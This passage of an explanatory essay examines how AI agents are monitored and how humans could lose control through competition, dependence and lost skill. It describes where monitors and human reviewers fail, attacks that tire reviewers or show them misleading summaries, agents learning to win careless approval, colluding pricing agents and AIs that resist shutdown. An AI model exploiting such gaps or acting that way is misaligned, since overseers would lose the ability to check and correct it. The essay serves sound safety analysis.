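Cutting an agent's error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent allows about five times as many steps between checks. So if agents become more reliable as fast as their activity grows, the number of checks need not rise. Li and colleagues also recommend a check before any irreversible action, however reliable the agent is.

The most ambitious way to scale oversight is to have AI systems monitor other AI systems. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated monitor blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent, and the monitor did not get worse as sessions went on. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with human approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the monitor. That comparison is weaker, because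 the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if users accept fewer interruptions. Still, the gap in the experiment is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that replacing human approval with software does not always weaken control.

A monitor can also make better use of human attention. Suppose six of the company's 60,000 hourly actions are dangerous. A random 1 per cent sample would include a dangerous action about once every 17 hours. A monitor that flagged 89 per cent of dangerous actions and 1 per cent of safe ones would raise about 605 alarms an hour. The same five reviewers could read nearly all of them, and would see about five of the six dangerous actions. But over 99 per cent of the alarms would be false, which would encourage reviewers to dismiss them without reading them.

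Claude Code's monitor avoids much of this problem by blocking risky actions automatically. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Automatic blocking saves people's attention, but it also makes them depend on the monitor to detect trouble.

### What the monitors miss

A monitor is most useful if it makes different mistakes from human reviewers. Anthropic's results allow a rough test of this. The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of the commands the monitor caught. Adding the testers to the monitor would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Perhaps the commands the monitor missed looked less dangerous to everyone. Six is a small number of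 cases, but the results give little reason to expect a tired human to catch what a monitor misses.

A second AI monitor may not help much either, because models often fail on the same cases. Li and colleagues prove that if two situations leave exactly the same record but only one is harmful, no monitor that reads only that record can classify both correctly, however capable it is. Adding more such monitors does not help. In their example, a scientific paper cites a work that does not exist. The reference may look perfect, so a checker has to search for the work. The remedy is to give the monitor an independent source of information.

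Interaction failures are especially likely to escape a monitor that examines one agent at a time. Claude Code's monitor checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Two pricing agents can keep prices high through a long series of small, apparently reasonable changes, none of which meets those criteria. Somebody would have to examine both sellers' behaviour over time to catch this, and sellers who profit from it have little reason to do so.

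Monitors can also fall out of date. If a company upgrades its agents overnight, its monitor may still be designed for the old ones. Carlucci and colleagues describe a more gradual decline in oversight, in which staff grant exceptions to the rules and remove alarms that have never detected a problem, while reviewers have more and more code to read. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once, so a fault that passes one is more likely to pass the rest.

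Attackers may also target the human reviewers. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Why a human in the loop does not prove control

Laws and company policies often require a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in a system's decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so the presence of a reviewer is little evidence that oversight works.

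Anthropic's testers could see the command and had the power to refuse it, but most of them approved it even though it was clearly dangerous. An auditor who checked only whether a person had approved each command would have found nothing wrong, because a record of approvals doesn't show whether the reviewer read the requests.

Careless approval could also make agents harder to supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat users' approval as a sign of success and train agents to get more of it. Tired users approve confident, simple summaries, so agents learn to produce them, even if nobody intends this, and users then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not a measured effect.

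One proposal is for companies to plant known errors in agents' work and count how many the reviewers catch. A missed error is direct evidence that the review is failing, and the company can respond by giving the reviewer a break, more training or fewer cases. Catching every planted error is weaker evidence that the review works, because a company can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. The reviewer might still miss a harmful pattern spread across several companies' agents.

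## Would competition push people out of decisions even if every AI obeyed its user?

A company could catch every planted error, keep perfect control of its own agents, and still feel forced to hand them more decisions because its rivals were doing so. This is the strongest form of the case for catastrophe, because it grants that each AI does what its user wants. It is enough that those who let AI act alone outcompete those who don't. As the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* (2025), the AIs need not be misaligned, misunderstand or disobey their instructions, turn on people, or collude.

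Suppose two freight companies each make £10 million a year, and a manager at each approves every contract. If one company lets its AI sign contracts in seconds without approval, it wins customers and makes £13 million, while its rival makes £6 million. If both do this, neither has an advantage and each makes £10 million again. Suppose also that each board would pay £2 million a year to keep the manager's approval, because it wants to know what the company is committing itself to. If both keep approval, the outcome is worth £12 million to each board. But each does better by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. Dropping it is worth £13 million instead of £12 million if the rival keeps approval, and £10 million instead of £8 million if the rival doesn't. So both drop it, and each ends up £2 million worse off by its own reckoning, even though neither AI has disobeyed anyone.

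This is the same kind of trap as Braess's road, and the main objection is that loyal, capable AIs would help people escape it. An AI that served its board well would point out the trap and help negotiate a deal to keep both managers, which would be worth £2 million a year to each side. People generally don't want to lose control of their companies or countries. On this view, their AIs would help them keep it, so aligning each system with its user would be enough.

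### Critch's walk to a restaurant

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch calls this sort of pressure a robust agent-agnostic process and illustrates it with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people take the lead at different times. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it. Similarly, shutting down or correcting a single AI system or company may be harder, and achieve less, than changing the conditions under which they all compete.

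In Critch's main story, the Production Web, software firms start selling an assistant that recommends more profitable business decisions, and managers find that it can also run their staff. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Soon, highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade mostly with one another and need nothing from anyone else. People receive cheap goods and generous redundancy payments. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they relied on. Courts can do little, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies are acting against humanity's long-term survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines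 don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with different actors.

| Version | Who hands over decisions first | How banks and governments respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers | Companies abandon the banks, and regulators lose track |
| 1b | Engineers | As in 1a |
| 1c | Managers | Banks automate to keep up. Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax or fall behind |
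| 1d | Companies that accept deals brokered by autonomous trading software | Governments react slowly because people are getting free houses and food |

The first three versions unfold over years, and most of the fourth happens within about a year. All four involve competitive pressure to produce, which Critch compares to a control loop that weeds out slower producers regardless of which jobs are automated first. The two kinds of remedy are to give each AI system the goal of not sidelining people and to ease the competition. Critch thinks both are valuable and probably necessary.

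In a shorter story, Flash War, two hostile countries each threaten all-out retaliation and build a system to detect attacks. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the resulting war kills everyone. In one version the retaliation is automatic. In the other, officers watch the screens, but they have public orders to retaliate, so their presence makes no difference. Both versions involve deterrence, with each side answering a threat with a threat. Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would make such a war less likely.

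The stories illustrate the term well, but they are weak evidence that the process would prevail in practice. Critch chose to end every version of the Production Web in extinction. A fifth version could just as easily have the countries in version 1c agree on common rules.

### What human work has protected

Kulveit and colleagues explain why the pressure might be more dangerous now than in earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues presented a version of their paper at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and by October 2026 the idea had reached the mainstream press, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026). They make six claims:

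1. Economies, governments and other large systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through actions such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of alignment weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
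5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The second claim matters most. Implicit alignment is easier to miss than explicit alignment, because people vote and shop on purpose, but nobody has ever seen a society without the implicit kind. For example, a mining company that doesn't care about its town still has to pay wages there, and those wages keep the shops open.

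| | Explicit alignment | Implicit alignment | What changes if AI does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People choose what to buy and where to work | Companies need workers, so people earn money to spend | Customers can still choose, but with less money behind the choice |
| Culture | People choose what to read, watch and repeat | People make culture and pass it on, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | Ideas can spread among machines whether or not they suit people |
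| State | People vote, campaign and protest | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, resign or refuse orders | A government can tax AI profits and use AI to enforce its decisions |

Kulveit and colleagues compare the last case with states that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil rather than by its citizens' wages has less need to keep them productive or to bargain with them over taxes, and such governments are often less accountable. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might become less accountable for the same reasons.

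The comparison with oil states is useful, but it may understate the danger, because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries, and a state with capable AI might not. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes are the crucial link and puts more weight on people's ability to stop work or rebel, which would also weaken. The comparison may also overstate the danger. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and many countries would likewise enter an AI economy with courts, parties and elections already in place.

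Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need to live. Suppose a family's income doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold. The family is better off, but its share of the economy falls to a fiftieth of its earlier level. If AI companies then bid up land and electricity until the family's income no longer covers its basic living costs, the loss becomes absolute.

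### Where would an obedient company's money go?

Soon after the Production Web appeared, Paul Christiano asked Critch where a company that served its shareholders perfectly would spend its proceeds against their interests. Like the companies in Critch's story, it would automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but the proceeds would still belong to its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, an AI that served people would work as hard to secure those as it had to build factories. In Critch's story, the companies' true objectives are opaque products of their training. To Christiano, that sounded like ordinary misalignment, with each system failing its own user.

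Critch replied with a story about a company run by an automated chief executive. At first it meets the board regularly and adjusts to what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without consulting them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal, partly because competition law discourages deals between rivals. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to treat "nearly aligned" as "aligned". A system that gets each decision right with a probability of 0.9999 is almost certain to get some of a million decisions wrong.

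Christiano answered that a chief executive who keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting from what it really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. The two were partly arguing about what "misalignment" means. They also disagreed about how much a company or country loses by taking people's wishes into account, and that loss can be calculated.

Christiano expected the loss to be tiny. If the average investor saves 99 per cent of income and a more human-minded one saves 95 per cent, Christiano estimated that the second investor's share of wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the fall is only about 30 per cent. Either way, the loss is gradual, and taxes routinely transfer more than that from big savers to small ones.

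The answer is very sensitive to the cost, though. The same formula applies to anyone whose wealth grows more slowly than the economy's.

| How much slower their wealth grows | Share left after the economy grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 4% slower | 69% |
| 10% slower | 40% |
| 50% slower | 1% |

Christiano's example covers the cost of spending some of the proceeds on people, which should indeed be small. Critch's board faces a different problem, the delay while people decide. That delay might be negligible if the directors meet twice a year to set goals, but ruinous if they have to approve every contract. So the objection works well for control over goals and less well for control over each step. People who only set the goals have to trust that the system understood them correctly.

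Carl Shulman raised another objection to Critch's argument. A few governments control most of the world's wealth and military force, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much less than human extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, the advisers would tell them that the race was going to kill everyone, including them. There are few enough of these governments for a deal to be feasible, so Shulman thought that aligning each AI reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk. Critch disagreed, putting at least a 10 per cent chance this century on two or more cultures racing their way to extinction, and about 3 per cent at most on a takeover by a single power. Those figures are personal judgements from 2021, and Critch had lowered both over the previous three years.

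Shulman's point is strong against the Production Web's final scenes, where the danger is obvious and deadly, but weaker against a slow loss of influence in a growing economy. In that case, an honest adviser could not tell a president that death was imminent, and might predict that the president would lose the next election by slowing down.

Competition may not be necessary to push people out of decisions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with no rivals, instructed to promote people's welfare, could remove their power to overrule it, because doing so may reduce a measure of their welfare very little. This argument applies to an AI that promotes welfare, though, and an obedient AI would leave that power in place if its users told it to. That is a reason to prefer obedience when it conflicts with promoting welfare.

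### An AI representative for everyone

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the most developed argument that alignment would be enough to keep people in control. He argues that people would ask their AIs what each way of running a company or country was likely to lead to, and would reject any that would end with humans losing all control. He thinks this would take little public spirit or even cooperation, because shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their own power and can vote to do so. To spread the benefit more widely, each person would have an AI representative to advise them and look after their interests.

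Kulveit answered in a June 2025 post, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Suppose, for illustration, that individuals now have 60 per cent of the world's influence, and companies and states 20 per cent each. If everyone gets an AI, companies and states will too, and they can afford better ones. A rich company can already hire better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, so a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. Someone with a cheap model would have much less chance against a company spending a fortune on computing power.

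Equal AIs would not fully solve this either. A company can have all its AIs share information and follow one plan, but a million citizens' AI representatives would serve a million different people, each of whom might prefer to leave the resisting to others. Trade unions and residents' groups have long had this problem, and obedience doesn't remove it, because an obedient AI takes on its user's reasons for not joining in. Kulveit still thinks AI representatives would help somewhat, and the original paper recommended developing them. But Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. One reader suggested going further, with a government-run assembly in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI representative, and a ban on more powerful private ones.

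There is little evidence on how much a stronger AI gains in a negotiation. Kulveit's research group began studying bargaining between unequal AIs, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. If computing power beyond a modest amount brought no better terms, cheap AI representatives would protect people fairly well.

Representatives may also gain influence over the people they represent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains control as its user stops second-guessing it. The system's own advice affects how quickly this happens, so a pre-launch test that only checks whether each answer is harmful will miss it. Someone who has followed good advice 500 times may not examine the next piece at all, which is dangerous if the adviser is subtly wrong. If the adviser is truly aligned, the user may still get the result they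 wanted but has lost the habit of deciding, so whether this counts as a loss of control depends on the definition.

People could lose influence before AIs act alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will first compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects people's values less well, important work could drift away from what people want, even though all of it still has a person's name on it.

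### A test with two groups

In the online debate over Greenblatt's position, one critic proposed a model to isolate the disagreement. Two groups, A and B, each have people and AIs, and only the more powerful group survives the week. The people in A ask their AIs to make the group as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. The critic predicted that A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

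Greenblatt replied that B's condition need not put it at much of a disadvantage. If B's AI is aligned, it can seek power exactly as A's does and defer to people only on what the power is eventually for. B should then win almost half the time. If alignment is still unsolved, B has to stop and work on it. Greenblatt supposed that B was equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that a month's delay gave it an even chance of solving alignment. To win with its people in charge, B must start more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, and its alignment work must succeed. The chance of both is 2/6 × 1/2, or 1/6.

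That is a third of its chance in the easy case, but Greenblatt sees this as a one-time loss. The critics think it would recur, as each new generation of AI brought new opportunities to trade safety for speed. If B's chances fell to a third of their previous level three times in a row, they would drop from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. The argument for disempowerment depends on some continuing loss of this sort, which nobody has measured. It also depends on a winner-takes-all contest, whereas most firms that are slightly less efficient than a rival survive with a smaller market share.

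### Why an off switch might not be enough

A 2025 post on shutdownable AIs describes eight ways disempowerment could become permanent even if people could make any system, however powerful, shut down on request without resisting. Some start with the people who can shut the AIs down, some with how the AIs are aligned, and the rest with the society around them.

The people in charge might willingly give up the ability to shut AIs down. They might come to believe that AIs have a right to life, or fear that a rival on the board would shut them down at a bad moment. A dictator might trust an AI successor more than a human one. Parliaments could pass laws against arbitrary shutdown that later prove hard to repeal. Or shutdown might still be possible but too harmful to carry out, because hospitals and food supplies would stop too.

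Competition can also stop companies from using the off switch. If a company that shuts down its AI loses its customers to one that doesn't, no company will do it alone. Each would like the others to shut theirs down first, so that it could overtake them before doing the same. Everyone could escape by acting together, and the post counts the loss as permanent only if they never manage to. This is a good reply to the idea that obedient AIs make a slide reversible by definition.

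However, some of the pathways involve failures of alignment. In these, a later and more powerful AI turns out to be misaligned, or competition gradually favours systems that happen to avoid shutdown. These risks are serious, but they don't show that obedient AI would be insufficient. The post describes what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely any of it is.

### Would the power leave human hands at all?

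Many critics think instead that AI could make most people's work worthless and leave a small group of owners, officials or generals in control. Greenblatt finds this quite plausible, but doubts that the people running institutions would lose control of them without first asking for advice. Another critic asked for a believable story of such a loss of control in which nobody gets rich, not even corrupt politicians, and no candidate wins by promising to stop wasting resources on machines while voters starve.

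Kulveit replies that leaders have less freedom than the critics assume. A chief executive or prime minister serves the institution as well as running it, and receives money and status for keeping it growing. If companies align AI with the institution instead of with any person, the AI could keep pursuing the institution's goals after everyone has stopped wanting to. This describes many real organisations well, but it doesn't explain why a leader with a loyal AI would never use it to escape the institution's demands. The critics' outcome seems at least as likely as Kulveit's, but it wouldn't reassure most people.

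Owning a share of the AI economy might protect a wider group. Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tyler Cowen answered the argument by assuming that people will own the AIs and so control them. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gives five reasons to doubt that ownership would protect people. Europe's landowning aristocrats had most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years.

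- The valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and could change again, for instance to computing power.
- Investors cannot easily buy a slice of everything, because much of the growth comes from new companies that no index fund holds yet.
- Owners cannot predict what a new venture will earn, so they cannot charge its operators the full value of their money, and some of the gain leaks away.
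- Even a small leak compounds.
- Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would widen the gap.

Millidge illustrates the fourth point with an example in which people lose 1 per cent of their share to AIs in each round of growth. At that rate, their share would take 69 rounds to halve. But Millidge thinks the share that goes to existing owners in a fast-changing economy is probably below 50 per cent. Even at 50 per cent each round, people would have less than 1 per cent after seven rounds.

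Both calculations assume that no wealth returns from AIs to people. If people lost 1 per cent of their wealth to AIs each round, but governments took 4 per cent of the AIs' wealth and gave it to people, people's share of the total would settle at 80 per cent. The calculations also assume that AIs can keep property for themselves, which depends on the law and on what their makers want. Millidge concedes that there is little direct economic reason to build AIs that work for themselves instead of for people. Mowshowitz expects many people to set AIs free anyway, because systems that act alone are more efficient.

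Alignment again makes a large difference. One reader of Millidge's post pointed out that perfectly loyal AIs would put today's owners in a much better position than the aristocrats were in. The owners would be like a lord who had a tenth of the country's capital and the complete devotion of a tenth of its industrialists and workers. That lord wouldn't need to understand the new industries, because their managers would be on his side. This answers Millidge's fifth point and much of the third.

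Readers disagreed about the history. Some replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, while others pointed to the French royal family and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples. Even if most noble families stayed comfortable, they no longer run their countries. That fits Millidge's forecast that people may live far better than today for decades or centuries while their share of the economy shrinks, and may keep political power longer than economic power. But ownership would not protect someone with no savings and no saleable skills, who would depend on other people's votes or generosity.

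### Disputes about facts and disputes about control

Critch and Christiano could agree on every definition and still give different answers, because several of these disagreements are about facts. These include how much speed a company loses by keeping people in charge, whether that loss recurs, how far a stronger AI can outbargain a weaker one, and whether rivals can make deals and keep them.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew what was going to happen. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* separates what it means for people to lose power from whether they will. Chin and colleagues summarise Bales as describing three ways people can lose power: AI systems rule over them (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). A pensioner living well on dividends from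 companies that no human understands has suffered only disenfranchisement. Chin and colleagues add that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. By that standard, the pensioner may have lost very little.

The same problem arises when a few people rule everyone else through obedient machines. Nearly everyone would have lost their say, though someone worried about machines replacing humanity might think catastrophe had been narrowly avoided because humans were still in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki note that deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count is partly a value judgement. They consider disempowerment permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain the influence they lost.

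How much control people have now is also disputed. Even a large majority in a democracy cannot reliably make a company switch off a data centre, let alone quickly, because laws and courts stand in the way. If control means that the public gets whatever it agrees on, people lost it long ago, for reasons that had little to do with AI. A few participants don't regard a peaceful loss of control as bad. One of Millidge's readers argued that sophisticated AIs might deserve a share of the future, much as children do, and that aristocrats who adapted to industry came to value other people's freedom more than their own rank.

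## If failure is gradual, is there time to turn back?

Most of the losses described in the previous section would take years, and people would be working, voting and reading the news throughout. Many critics consider this the main reason not to expect a catastrophe, because people can notice harm that builds slowly and correct it before the damage becomes permanent. These critics can accept that algorithms interact badly and that some loops grow. They dispute step 4, that the change becomes hard or impossible to reverse.

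### Why AI might change society slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. New methods, such as better language models, can arrive suddenly. Turning them into useful products takes longer, and people and organisations take longer still to change how they work.

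Electricity followed this pattern. Its effect barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Caution further slows the adoption of the riskiest uses. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone is likely to commit a crime, to make decisions about them. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution is sensible. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

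Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them as quickly as possible, its owner would switch it off long before putting it in charge of a factory. This caution should catch many faulty machines, but it is much less effective against failures caused by interaction, because each system can pass its tests alone, as both booksellers' programs would have done. People can also respond after a failure, as regulators did when they introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash.

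The evidence on adoption is mixed. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Those figures predate most of the agents described in earlier sections. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who had found that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These findings fit slow adoption, but they are a poor measure of dependence, because an accounts department can keep all its staff and raise their pay even after they stop checking the figures its software produces.

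Other evidence from the same month suggests that adoption could speed up. Google had announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement, partly because Google had not released the code, the logs or the thousands of lines of instructions. But they acknowledged growing evidence that teams of agents can do some kinds of work almost unaided for very long periods. That makes the need for someone to keep the agents on track less of an obstacle to adoption.

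Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, think the limits on how fast AI spreads are weakening more generally, because anyone can easily copy an improved model and connect it to existing work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption still takes time after a product becomes available, because people need to change their habits and learn its risks. This is convincing for first adoption but less so for upgrades. A company that already lets agents run its purchasing needs no new habits when its supplier installs a better model. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that effects may arrive gradually, but only "at first".

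Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect slow adoption to protect against everything. An attacker, for instance, doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. For such shocks, they rely on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks, and that they should have made this clearer. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track", but the May 2026 essay calls governments' record on resilience "underwhelming".

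### Comparing two lengths of time

People can correct a harm if they can detect it, decide what to do and act before it becomes impractical to reverse. This can be possible even when change is fast, but slow change does not guarantee it.

The Flash Crash passed, because the automatic pause came within minutes and the exchanges could still cancel the worst trades.

Suppose a water company lets AI agents run its treatment works. It can return to manual control as long as at least half of its experienced operators remain. But it trains no replacements, and 8 per cent of those remaining leave each year, so half have gone after a little over eight years. Managers take five years to notice that the agents have been neglecting maintenance, two to agree on a response and three to carry it out. This takes ten years in total, which is too long even though the decline is gradual. If they had noticed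 after three years, they would have finished just in time.

Turning back may still be possible when it would cause severe hardship, because the amount of hardship people will accept varies. In a war or a pandemic, they accept more than they would in an ordinary year, which helps the critics' case. People can also correct a technology's harms without giving it up. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and inequality, and that socialism rose in response. Many countries eventually dealt with the worst abuses through laws on working hours and safety, and kept the factories. So dependence on a technology is not dangerous in itself. It becomes dangerous once changing how the technology works or whom it serves would cause more hardship than people could bear.

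A change that leaves less time to turn back can also make people slower to respond. Two accounts of gradual catastrophe rely on this link.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine taking over. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

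Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People who no longer trust the news cannot agree on what is happening, governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

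Recoveries may be misleading if each one is incomplete. Suppose a society's ability to cope starts at 100 points. Each disruption takes away 10, and the society regains 8 before the next. After 30 disruptions and recoveries, it is down to 40, and a shock that takes away 50 points, which it could have survived at the start, would now destroy it. Yet each of the 30 recoveries looked like evidence that the system worked.

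The result depends entirely on the size of the recoveries. If the society regained 11 points each time because it learned something, it would end up stronger than it began. The trading curbs introduced after 2010 are an example of such learning. Kasirzadeh has no measurements to show that recoveries usually fall short, and recommends monitoring and simulations to find out.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. A better reason for concern is that a global collapse would leave no unaffected region to help the others rebuild.

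Narayanan and Kapoor discuss Kasirzadeh's distinction and share the concern about accumulating harms such as inequality, lost trust and democratic decline. They call these risks extremely serious but think they are unlikely to be existential. They also observe that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on people such as cyberattackers. This is fair, because the collapse in the 2040 scenario starts with a deliberate attack and so is not purely an interaction failure. But a severe solar storm might also have caused a society that fragile to collapse.

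### Harms that slow the response

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how harms could make one another worse. Bales concedes much to the critics by assuming that no single power dominates the world, that AI agents do not have insatiable goals, and that change is slow enough for people to keep up with it. Bales argues that AI could still cause several harms at once, that together they could do much more damage than they would separately, and that the total could be catastrophic.

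The main mechanism is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. False information makes it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong, which delays detection. Rich people may notice less, because the failure of a public hospital's computers matters little to someone who uses a private hospital. Since they also hold much of the power to act, decisions come later. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which leaves governments less able to act. Each response also uses up money and staff that the next one will need. At the peak of the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, British health services had little capacity for anything else.

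These effects can also form feedback loops. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation damages how society functions, unemployment rises, more people feel alienated, and alienated people are easier to deceive. Bales is most concerned about loops in which each round is nearly or just as strong as the last, which means their loop gain is close to 1, but does not estimate the gain of any of them.

Bales concedes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would prevent other harms, and that governments that used AI well might become more capable. Bales sets these possibilities aside because the paper's purpose is to work out how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies the ways a mission might fail. The paper makes a reasonable case that such a catastrophe is possible, but it does not show that harms would accumulate faster than people could correct them.

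Bales considers a hostile takeover by AI as one possible ending. A society that had already given AI systems most of its important decisions, and could no longer agree on what was happening, would be less able to prevent a takeover. A slow decline could therefore make a sudden disaster more likely, which is a reason not to find the gradual scenario reassuring.

### What happens to skills that people stop using

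Lost skill could affect both lengths of time in the test. People who no longer do a job may be slower to notice when AI does it badly, and they need longer to take it back. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) draws on several studies of this kind of loss, two of which involve AI.

In the first study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. The doctors had used AI for about 12 weeks to help them find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When they worked without it, they found at least one adenoma in about 22 per cent of examinations, compared with about 28 per cent before the AI was introduced, a relative fall of 21 per cent. This was an observational before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the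 difference. The study also cannot show whether the doctors would have kept getting worse or recovered after a few weeks of practice.

In the second, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested high-school students in Turkey. Some had unrestricted access to GPT-4 during four 90-minute practice sessions. In an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints but not answers, and did no worse than the students without AI. Because the study compared different groups of students, it shows that the first group learned less, not that they forgot something they already knew. This matters most for the supply of future experts, because a profession could lose a skill if its trainees never properly learned it, even if no one forgot it.

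Similar problems predate modern AI. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 38 per cent of airline pilots with long experience of autopilots failed basic tests of situational awareness. Their hand-flying skills had held up well, which suggests that some skills fade much faster than others.

Losing a skill is often harmless. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division, and the time saved can go into learning something more useful. Park and colleagues tested the effect of reusing time this way in a version of their model with two skills. Moving the freed time to the second skill helped a little, but only while AI was good at the first and poor at the second. Once AI was good at both, people's skills in both declined.

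### A model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues describe the change in people's skill with one equation:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

H is people's skill at some kind of work, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete mastery), and dH/dt is how fast that skill changes. D is delegation, the share of the work they hand to AI.

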